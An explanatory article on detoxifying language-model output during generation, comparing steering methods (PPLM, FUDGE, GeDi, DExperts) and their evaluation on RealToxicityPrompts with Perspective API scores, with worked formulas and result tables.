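# Steering language models away from toxic text during generation: DExperts, related methods and their reliance on toxicity classifiers

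## Why do language models write toxic text, and how is it measured?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Developers train it on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and some of that text is abusive. The model can therefore produce insults, slurs and threats, sometimes after an inoffensive opening. Researchers use the term "detoxification" for reducing such output.

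One way to make a language model's output less toxic is steering, which changes the output during generation without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The model being steered is called the base model. DExperts, a steering method from 2021, runs two small language models alongside the base model, one trained on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic comments. It uses the difference between their predictions to adjust the base model's word probabilities. Related methods steer using a classifier, a reward model (a model that scores text for a desired quality) or the base model's own internal representations.

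To test whether steering methods work, researchers must measure toxicity in thousands of texts. Most have used Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It will remain active only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### How a model generates text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

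pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and t is the temperature, often set to 1. A lower temperature gives more weight to tokens that were already likely.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and after "The film was" the logits were 2 for "good", 1 for "long" and 0 for "garbage". At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to each other token by about 2.7. DExperts and several related methods change the logits in this way.

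The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same opening can therefore lead to a harmless sentence on one run and an insult on another.

Drawing from the full vocabulary often produces incoherent text. Each unlikely token has a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them, so together they come up fairly often. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, sets all the others to zero and rescales the rest. With a threshold of 0.9 in the example above, "good" and "long" remain, with new probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and "garbage" cannot appear. Nucleus sampling does not specifically prevent toxicity, because an insult may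 well be among the most probable tokens after a hostile opening.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had 12 equally likely options. Researchers usually read a lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text, but below some level this no longer holds.

Holtzman and colleagues compared ways of choosing each token with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Human-written web text had a perplexity of 12.38. Always choosing the most probable token produced text with a perplexity of 1.50, and 74% of the texts ended in a repetitive loop. Sampling from the full vocabulary gave a perplexity of 22.73. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 gave 13.13, the closest to the perplexity of human text among the methods compared.

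### What counts as toxic

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. A comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Because the definition depends on how people react, it includes threats made in clean language but generally excludes false claims made politely.

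Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 to help publishers and platforms run their comment sections (Jigsaw, *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*). A user sends in a text and receives a score between 0 and 1. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9. The service also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, but studies of steering mostly use the general toxicity score and count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Many researchers read the score as the probability that a reader would find the text toxic, but *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) disputes this interpretation.

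### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, the test that much of the later work on steering uses. They wanted natural openings like those an autocomplete system might receive, so they took sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

They scored the sentences with Perspective API and sampled 25,000 from each of four score bands: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so a plain random sample would have contained very few. They then cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt for a model to continue and keeping the second as the human continuation, and scored each half separately. After some filtering, the set held 21,744 toxic and 77,272 non-toxic prompts, averaging about 12 tokens.

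Half of the sampled sentences were toxic, but little more than a fifth of the prompts were, because the offensive part of a sentence is usually in only one half. At least a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore be harmless beginnings of sentences that scored as toxic overall. Since the non-toxic prompts are not a random sample of everyday writing, the results probably overstate how often a model would turn toxic in ordinary use.

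For each prompt, the model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which Perspective API scores. Two metrics summarise the result:

- expected maximum toxicity: the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts;
- toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Here is a small example with invented scores and four continuations per prompt instead of 25.

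| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.62, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.08, 0.12, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.30 | No |
| C | 0.45, 0.91, 0.55, 0.20 | 0.91 | Yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.91, which is 0.61. The toxicity probability is 0.67 because two of the three prompts produced at least one toxic continuation, although only three of the twelve continuations are toxic. Both metrics are based on the worst continuation for each prompt and tend to rise with the number of continuations, so results from studies that use different numbers are not comparable.

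### What the 2020 tests found

GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.88 after toxic prompts and 0.48 after non-toxic ones. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 and 0.51, respectively. The other models that Gehman and colleagues tested did about as badly. GPT-3, which was more than a thousand times larger than the GPT-2 version tested, had toxicity probabilities of 0.87 and 0.50.

GPT-2's figure of 0.48 means that 48% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic text in 25 tries. The share of all its continuations that were toxic may be far below one half. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance per continuation would be enough to produce this figure. Real prompts differ in risk, which pushes the true average above 2.6%. For a product that answers millions of requests, even 2.6% would be a serious problem.

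For 327 prompts, every model tested, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked innocent but ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which many different words could follow.

These are older results for models without safety training. Newer base models behave in a broadly similar way, while versions trained further to follow instructions do better. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It reports toxicity probabilities of 98.75% after toxic prompts and 20.33% after non-toxic prompts for the base version, compared with 62.79% and 2.58% for the instruction-following version. The paper used different prompts and describes toxicity probability as an average score,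 so its percentages can be compared with each other but not with the 2020 ones.

### Where the toxicity comes from

The most obvious source of toxic text is the training data. Gehman and colleagues scored the roughly 8 million web documents that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2 and found that 4.3%, or about 340,000, were toxic, even though OpenAI had already excluded pages from a list of offensive Reddit communities. In the OpenWebText Corpus, an open imitation of that collection, the share was 2.1%.

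The researchers also found that at least 3% of the OpenWebText documents had been linked in Reddit communities that Reddit later banned or placed under restricted access. News sites rated poorly for factual reliability had a higher proportion of toxic pages than reliable ones. Books can be a source of toxic text too. GPT-1, an earlier OpenAI model, was trained on books that contained a good deal of it, and had the highest toxicity of the five models without detoxification.

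Later data collections still contain toxic text. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had a language model label 3 million pages from three large web collections. It classed 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, 2.1% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages. The paper's definition of toxicity is broader than Perspective's and includes misinformation, self-harm and illegal activity, so the percentages do not show whether toxicity has risen or fallen since 2020. The results do show that keyword lists are a weak filter, since C4 and FineWeb had both been filtered with them.

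None of this proves that toxic data causes toxic output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained a series of small models on the same amount of clean web text and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 31 out of 100 with no 4chan posts and 46 with 10%.

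The same experiment gives a reason not to remove all toxic text before training. When the researchers steered both models by shifting their internal activations, the model trained with 4chan data became less toxic than the other, scoring 20 compared with 25 at the weakest steering setting. They argue that a model trained on more examples of toxicity forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which is easier to suppress.

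Language models also tend to continue in the style of the prompt, so a hostile prompt makes a hostile continuation more probable. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared a large Google model's continuations with the human ones in RealToxicityPrompts. As the prompts became more toxic, so did the model's continuations. The human continuations became slightly less toxic, because the abuse in this dataset tends to be confined to one half of the sentence.

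### Two simple remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a word filter. Gehman and colleagues took a public list of swearwords and slurs and set the logit of any token that would complete a listed word to minus infinity, so that its probability became zero. This lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability only from 0.48 to 0.43 after non-toxic prompts, and from 0.88 to 0.81 after toxic ones. A model that has learned from people can still insult and threaten in ordinary words, as they do. A filter also blocks the listed words in harmless uses, such as quotation.

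The other remedy is domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which means training the base model further on non-toxic text. The researchers ranked web documents by their Perspective scores, took about 150,000 from the least toxic 2% and continued GPT-2's training on them, with much better results.

| GPT-2 version | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
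| Unchanged | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Word filter | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| DAPT on non-toxic text | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The gain came with little loss of general language ability, as perplexity on unseen web text rose only from 18.04 to 18.57. As a check in the other direction, further training on toxic documents raised the figure for non-toxic prompts to 0.77, which again suggests that the training data is a cause.

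Even after DAPT, almost one in four non-toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. The procedure also requires access to the model's weights and enough computing power to train it, and developers have to repeat it for every new base model. The GPT-2 version in these experiments had 124 million parameters (weights) and was the largest the team's budget allowed. The team could use GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, only through OpenAI's paid interface, and did not attempt DAPT on it.

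Steering at generation time is practical because it doesn't require retraining the base model. It changes the model's probabilities or internal states as the model writes.

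## How can a classifier's score change the next word?

One simple way to use a toxicity classifier is to let the base model write several continuations and keep the one rated least toxic. This discards most of the generated text, and it fails if every continuation is toxic. Steering methods use the score earlier, while the program is choosing each token.

### Combining two probabilities

Let *a* stand for the wanted attribute, here "not toxic". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, gives the probability of a next token x when the text must have the attribute:

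P(x | text so far, a) = P(x | text so far) × P(a | text so far + x) / P(a | text so far)

The base model supplies P(x | text so far), the probability that the next token is x. A classifier supplies P(a | text so far + x), the probability that the text has attribute a once x is added. By Bayes' rule, the probability of x given both the text so far and the attribute is the product of these two, divided by P(a | text so far). This denominator is the same for every token, so the program can ignore it and rescale the products to add up to 1.

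Here is the earlier example of "The film was", with invented classifier scores.

| Token | Base probability | Probability of "not toxic" with this token | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.637 | 0.72 |
| long | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.216 | 0.24 |
| garbage | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.036 | 0.04 |

Multiplying the probabilities has the same effect as adding the logarithm of the classifier's probability to each token's logit.

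The third column is difficult to fill in. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the program would have to run the classifier on about 50,000 slightly different texts to choose one token. A continuation of 20 tokens would take about a million runs. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) point out in *GeDi* that these runs take less computation if the classifier reads from left to right, because it can reuse its earlier work. A classifier that reads in both directions, such as Google's BERT, has to process the whole text again for each candidate.

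Considering only a few likely tokens can save time, but it does not always work. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) tried this for positive and negative sentiment in *Plug and Play Language Models*, sampling from the five most probable tokens after reweighting. Human raters found the intended sentiment in 18.9% of the texts, compared with 19.3% for unsteered GPT-2 in a parallel test. This is probably because one extra token rarely determines the sentiment of a passage, so all five candidates receive nearly the same score.

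Another shortcut is to give each token the same toxicity score in every context. Gehman and colleagues learned such scores from toxic and non-toxic web documents and added them to GPT-2's logits. Toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.39 after non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.80 after toxic ones. The method did a little better than their word filter but has a similar weakness, because it gives "trash" the same score whether the word is an insult or refers to household waste.

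PPLM, FUDGE and GeDi each take the context into account without running a full classifier on every token in the vocabulary.

### PPLM: following the classifier's gradient

Dathathri and colleagues' method, PPLM, changes the base model's internal state instead of scoring tokens one by one. As GPT-2 processes a text, each layer stores vectors (lists of numbers) for every token, and earlier tokens affect the next prediction only through these vectors. PPLM shifts the vectors without changing the model's weights.

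The classifier is very small. It is a single layer that takes the average of the base model's final hidden states, the vectors from which the model makes its predictions. For each new token, the program goes through these steps:

1. The base model computes probabilities for the next token.
2. The program averages the candidate tokens' vectors, weighted by those probabilities, and runs the model one step further on this average. The classifier scores the result.
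3. The program computes the gradient of that score, which shows how a small change in each stored number would raise or lower it. It then moves the stored vectors a short distance in the direction that makes the wanted attribute more probable.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, usually three to ten times.
5. The base model recomputes its probabilities from the shifted vectors, and the program draws a token.

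If H is the set of stored vectors, ΔH the shift and g the gradient of log P(a | H + ΔH), each update is:

ΔH ← ΔH + s · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, which the program computes separately for each layer, and s is the step size. In the detoxification experiment γ was 1, so every step moved each layer's vectors a distance of s. A single gradient covers every possible small change to the vectors, so PPLM does not need to try tokens individually.

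A program that followed only the classifier's gradient would soon produce unnatural text that scores well. PPLM has two safeguards against this. The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the shifted model's predictions and the original ones. The program includes this penalty in the gradient, with a weight of 0.01. It then blends the two sets of predictions before drawing a token:

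p(new) ∝ p(shifted)^0.9 × p(base)^0.1

If the shift raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, the blend gives 0.079 before rescaling. If the shift raises it from one in a million to 0.10, the blend gives only 0.032. The base model's probabilities therefore still limit tokens that make little sense in context.

These safeguards fail if the steps are too large. In one demonstration, Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards science, using a list of science words instead of a classifier. The model wrote a readable passage about potatoes and health at a step size of 0.01, but at 0.1 it wrote a few words and then repeated "experiment" until the end.

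PPLM can also generate several texts and keep the best one. In the sentiment test, raters found the intended sentiment in 39.6% of texts with gradient steering alone, 41.5% when the program kept the best of ten unsteered texts, and 73.7% with both methods. The detoxification test used gradient steering alone.

For that test, the team trained the classifier on comments from Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public competition. Four volunteers then labelled texts from GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters) as toxic or not toxic. Some texts began with a single word naming an ethnic or religious group, and others with one of ten "adversarial triggers", nonsensical strings that a search procedure had found to make GPT-2 write racist text.

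| Opening | Toxic texts, unsteered | Toxic texts, PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Ten adversarial triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |

The effect on the triggers is far too large to be chance. For the ordinary words, none of the three differences is statistically significant. In total, 15 of 150 texts were toxic without steering and 10 of 150 with it. Dathathri and colleagues write that PPLM works well on both kinds of opening, but their data support this only for the triggers.

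### Why two papers disagree about PPLM

Later tests on RealToxicityPrompts gave conflicting results on how well PPLM works after non-toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues reported that it cut expected maximum toxicity from 0.51 to 0.32, the best result of any method they tried. A year later, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reported almost no effect, with a fall from 0.527 to 0.520, though the two experiments differed in several ways.

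| | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model steered with PPLM | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
| Unsteered model for comparison | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large |
| Continuations per prompt, PPLM | 10 | 25 |
| Continuations per prompt, unsteered | 25 | 25 |
| Token choice, PPLM | 10 most probable tokens | nucleus sampling, 0.9 |
| Token choice, unsteered | nucleus sampling, 0.9 | nucleus sampling, 0.9 |
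| Step size | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Prompts for PPLM | 10,000, toxic and non-toxic | 1,000, non-toxic |
| Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | 0.51 → 0.32 | 0.527 → 0.520 |
| Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.520 → 0.518 |

Both metrics tend to rise with the number of continuations. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 per prompt for the unsteered model but only 10 for PPLM, because PPLM was so slow.

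The smaller number of tries could account for up to four-fifths of PPLM's apparent improvement, but not all of it. At the earlier estimate of a uniform 2.6% risk per continuation, ten unsteered continuations would give a toxicity probability of 0.23 instead of 0.48. If the prompts differ in risk, the figure would be higher than 0.23, because very risky prompts produce toxic text within ten tries anyway. PPLM's 0.17 should therefore be compared with a number between 0.23 and 0.48. For toxic prompts, the same calculation gives a range of 0.57 to 0.88, compared with 0.49 for PPLM.

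PPLM's sampling method probably also helped. It sampled only from the ten most probable tokens at each step, while nucleus sampling can include hundreds. After a harmless opening, a slur is more likely to be among those hundreds than in the top ten. Neither paper reports testing unsteered GPT-2 with ten continuations and top-ten sampling, which would show how much of the fall was due to PPLM itself.

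Model size does not explain the first result. Gehman and colleagues compared unsteered GPT-2 small and medium under the same conditions and found expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and 0.50 after non-toxic prompts.

Liu and colleagues used steps ten times longer, so they did not simply steer too gently either. They retrained the classifier for the larger model and chose from five step sizes, looking for the best balance between toxicity and fluency. Krause and colleagues also chose a long step, 0.25, when they used PPLM to control sentiment in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. However, Liu and colleagues chose their step size using only 20 prompts, and a more thorough search might have found better settings.

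Liu and colleagues' comparison is fairer because the steered and unsteered models were the same size and used the same number of continuations and the same sampling method. Its difference of 0.007 is about as large as the random error expected with 1,000 prompts. On this evidence, PPLM did little or nothing to reduce GPT-2 large's toxicity after non-toxic prompts. It may have done more for GPT-2 medium, but the fall from 0.51 to 0.32 overstates the effect. The volunteers' labels in the original experiment also showed no clear benefit for ordinary openings.

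PPLM needs access to the model's internal vectors, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface do not usually provide. It also repeats its updates for every token, which makes it too slow for live conversation. To avoid this delay, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, used PPLM to generate replies in a given style, then trained small add-on modules on those replies, leaving the dialogue model's original weights unchanged. The model then no longer needed the classifier or its gradient during a conversation. Separate classifiers found the wanted style or topic in 70% of replies from the modules and 50% of replies from PPLM. The styles and topics included positive, negative and sport, but not toxicity.

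### FUDGE: predicting how the text will end

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) works directly on the base model's output probabilities and needs no access to its internals. The method follows Bayes' rule closely, but its classifier estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates whether the text so far has it.

The classifier learns to score unfinished text by training on every beginning of each training text, paired with the label of the whole text. Suppose the comment "You people are idiots" is labeled "toxic". It yields four training examples with that label: "You", "You people", "You people are" and "You people are idiots". Many harmless comments also start with "You", so the classifier learns to give this beginning a middling score. It gives a more confident score to beginnings that usually lead to one kind of comment.

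Harmless-looking prompts, such as those ending in "full of", can lead to an insult, so it helps if the classifier can predict how a sentence will end. Suppose the base model gives "full" and "tired" equal probability after "I'm starting to think she's". Neither word is offensive, so an ordinary classifier might give both a non-toxic score of 0.99, which leaves them equally likely. A classifier that has learned how such sentences tend to end might give "full" a 0.50 chance of a non-toxic ending and "tired" a 0.95 chance. Multiplying these by the base model's probabilities and rescaling gives "full" a probability of 0.34 and "tired" 0.66, so steering begins one or two words before the offensive word would appear.

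To generate a token, the program takes the 200 most probable candidates from the base model, runs the classifier on each, multiplies the classifier's probability by the base model's, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Running the classifier 200 times per token is practical because it is much smaller than the base model. To control several attributes at once, the program adds the log-probabilities from several classifiers.

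If the classifier were perfect and the program scored the whole vocabulary, FUDGE would give the same result as letting the base model write freely and discarding every text without the attribute. Yang and Klein say that in practice FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute, because the classifier makes mistakes and the program scores only the top 200 candidates.

The choice of training text introduces another approximation. Yang and Klein trained their classifiers for poetry and topic control on ten million texts generated by GPT-2, so the classifiers learned how GPT-2 tends to continue a sentence. A toxicity classifier trained on human comments would learn how people continue sentences, which may differ from how the base model continues them.

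The FUDGE paper mentions detoxification as a possible use but includes no toxicity experiment. Its tests covered three other tasks:

- Poetry: the model had to complete a couplet with the right metre, a rhyme and a full stop at the end of the line. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases and PPLM in none. Yang and Klein suggest that the base model's last layer, which PPLM's classifier reads, does not hold metre and rhyme in an accessible form.
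- Topic: in a direct comparison, human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic.
- Formality: FUDGE made translations from Spanish slightly more formal without making them less accurate. The average formality score rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with a translation model adapted to the test data.

These results show that predicting the ending can work well for some attributes. They are only indirect evidence about toxicity.

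### GeDi: scoring every token at once

GeDi gets classification scores for the entire vocabulary from a second, smaller language model, called the guide. The guide trains on texts that start with a label, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic", and learns to predict how a text with that label continues.

Generating text directly from such a model under the "non-toxic" label works poorly. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web documents labelled this way, and using the "non-toxic" label reduced toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.44.

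Krause and colleagues use the labelled model as a classifier instead. Like any language model, it computes probabilities for all possible next tokens in one pass. The program runs it once with each label and compares the results, so scoring every candidate token takes two passes rather than tens of thousands. If "idiot" has a probability of 0.020 under the "toxic" label and 0.001 under "non-toxic", the word is evidence of toxicity, whereas a word like "article" might have the same probability under both and give no evidence either way.

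The comparison also cancels out whatever the two labels have in common. In one experiment, Krause and colleagues trained a guide on film reviews and prompted it with the openings of book chapters. When the guide itself wrote positive continuations, raters thought 61% resembled film reviews. When it steered GPT-2 XL, they thought 2% did. Words typical of film reviews are common under both the positive and the negative label, so the comparison does not favor them.

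#### From token probabilities to a class probability

Bayes' rule turns the guide's predictions into the probability that a text belongs to the wanted class c. For a text of t tokens, GeDi uses this formula:

P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(c) · P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(k/t) / Σ P(c′) · P(x₁…xₜ | c′)^(k/t)

The sum covers both labels. P(x₁…xₜ | c) is the probability of the whole text under label c, the product of its tokens' probabilities. P(c) is the prior, the probability of label c before reading any text, and k is a scale the guide learns in training.

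The exponent k/t corrects for length. Without it, small differences between the two labels would multiply with every token, and after a few dozen tokens the class probability would be close to 0 or 1 whatever came next. Dividing by t makes the result depend on the average difference per token. Krause and colleagues found that this made generation more reliable for texts of varying length. It also makes each new token change the class probability less as the text grows.

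#### The exponent omega

The program then combines the class probability with the base model's prediction:

P(new) ∝ P(base) × P(c | text so far + x)^ω

When ω (omega) is 1, this is Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues set ω to 30. The table shows how strongly GeDi then favours one token over another when the base model assigns both the same probability.

| Class probabilities of the two tokens | Preference at ω = 1 | Preference at ω = 30 |
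|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 1.01 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.1 to 1 | 34 to 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.25 to 1 | 808 to 1 |

With an exponent of 30, a token with a class probability of 0.8 must be 34 times as likely under the base model as one with a class probability of 0.9 to have the same chance of being chosen. When both tokens are almost certainly harmless, their relative chances depend mostly on the base model. The steering becomes severe only when the guide assigns a lower probability to the text being acceptable.

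Bayes' rule doesn't justify an exponent this large, and Krause and colleagues describe their formula as a heuristic that worked well in practice. Yang and Klein note that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant could also make FUDGE steer harder. They chose not to because the resulting distribution would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

#### Filtering and training

After reweighting, GeDi removes some tokens altogether. It ranks all tokens by class probability and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose reweighted probabilities add up to at least 0.2. It also keeps every other token with a class probability above 0.8. It then sets the probabilities of the remaining tokens to zero and rescales those of the tokens it kept. The 0.8 rule keeps a wide choice of words when most of them are safe. After a hostile opening, no token may score above 0.8, but the 0.2 rule ensures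 that some candidates remain.

Training a guide only to predict text does not make it a very good classifier. Krause and colleagues therefore combine two losses, quantities that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = λ · L(text) + (1 − λ) · L(label)

L(text) is the usual language-model loss, the average negative log-probability of each token given the earlier tokens and the label. L(label) is the negative log-probability of the correct label given the whole text, computed with the length-corrected formula. With λ = 1, the guide learns only to predict text. Lower values of λ made the guide a more accurate classifier but a worse predictor of text.

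#### Toxicity results

For detoxification, the researchers trained 345-million-parameter guides on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from the Jigsaw competition that also supplied PPLM's training data. The guides steered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The prompts were openings of toxic comments, chosen because they were likely to provoke aggressive text but were not plainly toxic themselves. Human raters scored 100 texts per model for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4.

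| Model | Toxicity (lower is better) | Linguistic quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GeDi, mixed loss (λ = 0.6) | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| GeDi, text loss only (λ = 1) | 1.13 | 3.25 |

Both guides made the text significantly less toxic without lowering its quality. The mixed loss did not reduce toxicity more than the ordinary loss did. Average toxicity fell well over halfway to 1, the lowest possible score. The program always chose the most probable token, so each prompt had only one continuation, and the experiment cannot show how toxic the worst of 25 random continuations would be.

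At first, the guide trained with the mixed loss unexpectedly caused some texts to stop mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues think this happened because a text can turn toxic until it is finished, so ending it early was the surest way to get a high non-toxic score. They solved the problem by raising the prior probability of "non-toxic" from 0.5 to about 0.88. This increased the class probabilities of all tokens, so they had to raise the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.97 to keep the filter effective.

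The GeDi paper compares GeDi with PPLM only on sentiment. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), texts meant to be negative averaged 1.98 for GeDi and 2.62 for PPLM, while the averages for texts meant to be positive were close, at 3.65 and 3.53.

Liu and colleagues used the guide that Krause and colleagues had released to steer GPT-2 large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations for each. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.363, and toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.217. In the same comparison, PPLM barely changed either figure.

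## How does DExperts steer with two small language models?

DExperts uses two language models, an expert trained on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. It subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and adds the difference directly to the base model's logits. GeDi instead turns a second language model's predictions into a probability that the text is non-toxic, then uses that probability to reweight the base model's tokens.

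### The formula

Let z be the base model's logits for the next token, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's. Liu and colleagues compute the new probabilities as follows:

P(new) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The number α (alpha) is the control strength. At 0 the base model's output is unchanged, and higher values steer it more strongly. The toxicity experiments used α = 2.

The same rule can be written with probabilities:

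P(new) ∝ P(base) × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

The two forms are equivalent because a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax. Adding α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the logit therefore multiplies the token's probability by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

For each new token, the program goes through these steps:

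1. All three models read the text so far and compute their logits.
2. The program discards the tokens that are unlikely under the base model.
3. It adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the logits of the remaining tokens.
4. It applies softmax, draws a token at random and adds it to the text that all three models will read next.

The DExperts paper illustrates the method with the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose only three tokens could follow, with these invented probabilities.

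| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | P⁺ / P⁻ | New probability, α = 1 | New probability, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| his | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

At α = 2, the product for "his" is 0.3 × 2.5² = 1.875. The products for "her" and "a" are 0.056 and 0.45, so the probability of "his" is 1.875 / 2.38, or 0.79.

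A word filter would not block "her", which is harmless in almost every sentence. Here it probably leads to a description of an assault, and the anti-expert gives it three times the probability that the expert does. A token with a ratio above 1 can still become less likely. In the table, "a" has a ratio of 1.5, but its probability falls at α = 2 because "his" gains so much more.

### Why the base model cuts the list first

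DExperts removes unlikely tokens using only the base model's probabilities, before it applies the ratio P⁺ / P⁻, because that ratio is unreliable for rare tokens. Ordinary nucleus sampling removes them later, just before drawing a token.

Suppose a nonsensical token has a probability of 0.00001 under the base model, 0.001 under the expert and 0.00001 under the anti-expert. Both small models give it a low probability, but the ratio of expert to anti-expert is 100. At α = 2, DExperts would multiply the base probability by 100², or 10,000, raising it to 0.1 before rescaling, so the token could plausibly be sampled instead of a sensible one. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a few such tokens could spoil many sentences.

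The program therefore applies the nucleus cut, with a threshold of 0.9, to the base model's own probabilities and sets the logits of the excluded tokens to minus infinity, so no ratio, however large, can bring them back. It then samples from all the remaining tokens without a second cut.

This protects fluency but limits the steering, because DExperts can only choose among continuations that were already fairly likely under the base model. If all of them lead to an insult, it can at best favour the mildest one.

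### How the ratio relates to a classifier

DExperts has no separate classifier, but its ratio has a precise meaning as classification evidence. Suppose the two small models were perfect, so that P⁺(x) was the probability of token x in a non-toxic text and P⁻(x) its probability in a toxic one, both given the text so far. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(non-toxic | text + x) = P(non-toxic | text) × P⁺(x) / P(x | text)

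P(toxic | text + x) = P(toxic | text) × P⁻(x) / P(x | text)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(x | text). What remains is a statement about odds, the probability of non-toxic divided by the probability of toxic:

odds(text + x) = odds(text) × P⁺(x) / P⁻(x)

The ratio is thus the factor by which the new token changes the odds that the text is non-toxic. In the example, "his" multiplies the odds by 2.5 and "her" divides them by 3. The odds for the text so far are the same for every candidate, so they disappear when the program rescales the probabilities. This means that the DExperts formula is equivalent to:

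P(new) ∝ P(base) × odds(text + x)^α

Krause and colleagues' formula for GeDi has the same structure, but it uses the probability that the text is non-toxic instead of the odds, with an exponent ω of 30. Because a probability cannot exceed 1 but odds have no upper limit, GeDi's steering fades when the text so far is clearly harmless, while DExperts' steering does not.

The next table compares two tokens that are equally likely under the base model. One raises the odds that the text is non-toxic by 10%, and the other lowers them by 10%. The figures leave out GeDi's length correction, which would change the exact numbers but not the pattern.

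| Odds that the text so far is non-toxic | GeDi's preference for the better token, ω = 30 | DExperts' preference, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 to 100 | 390 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
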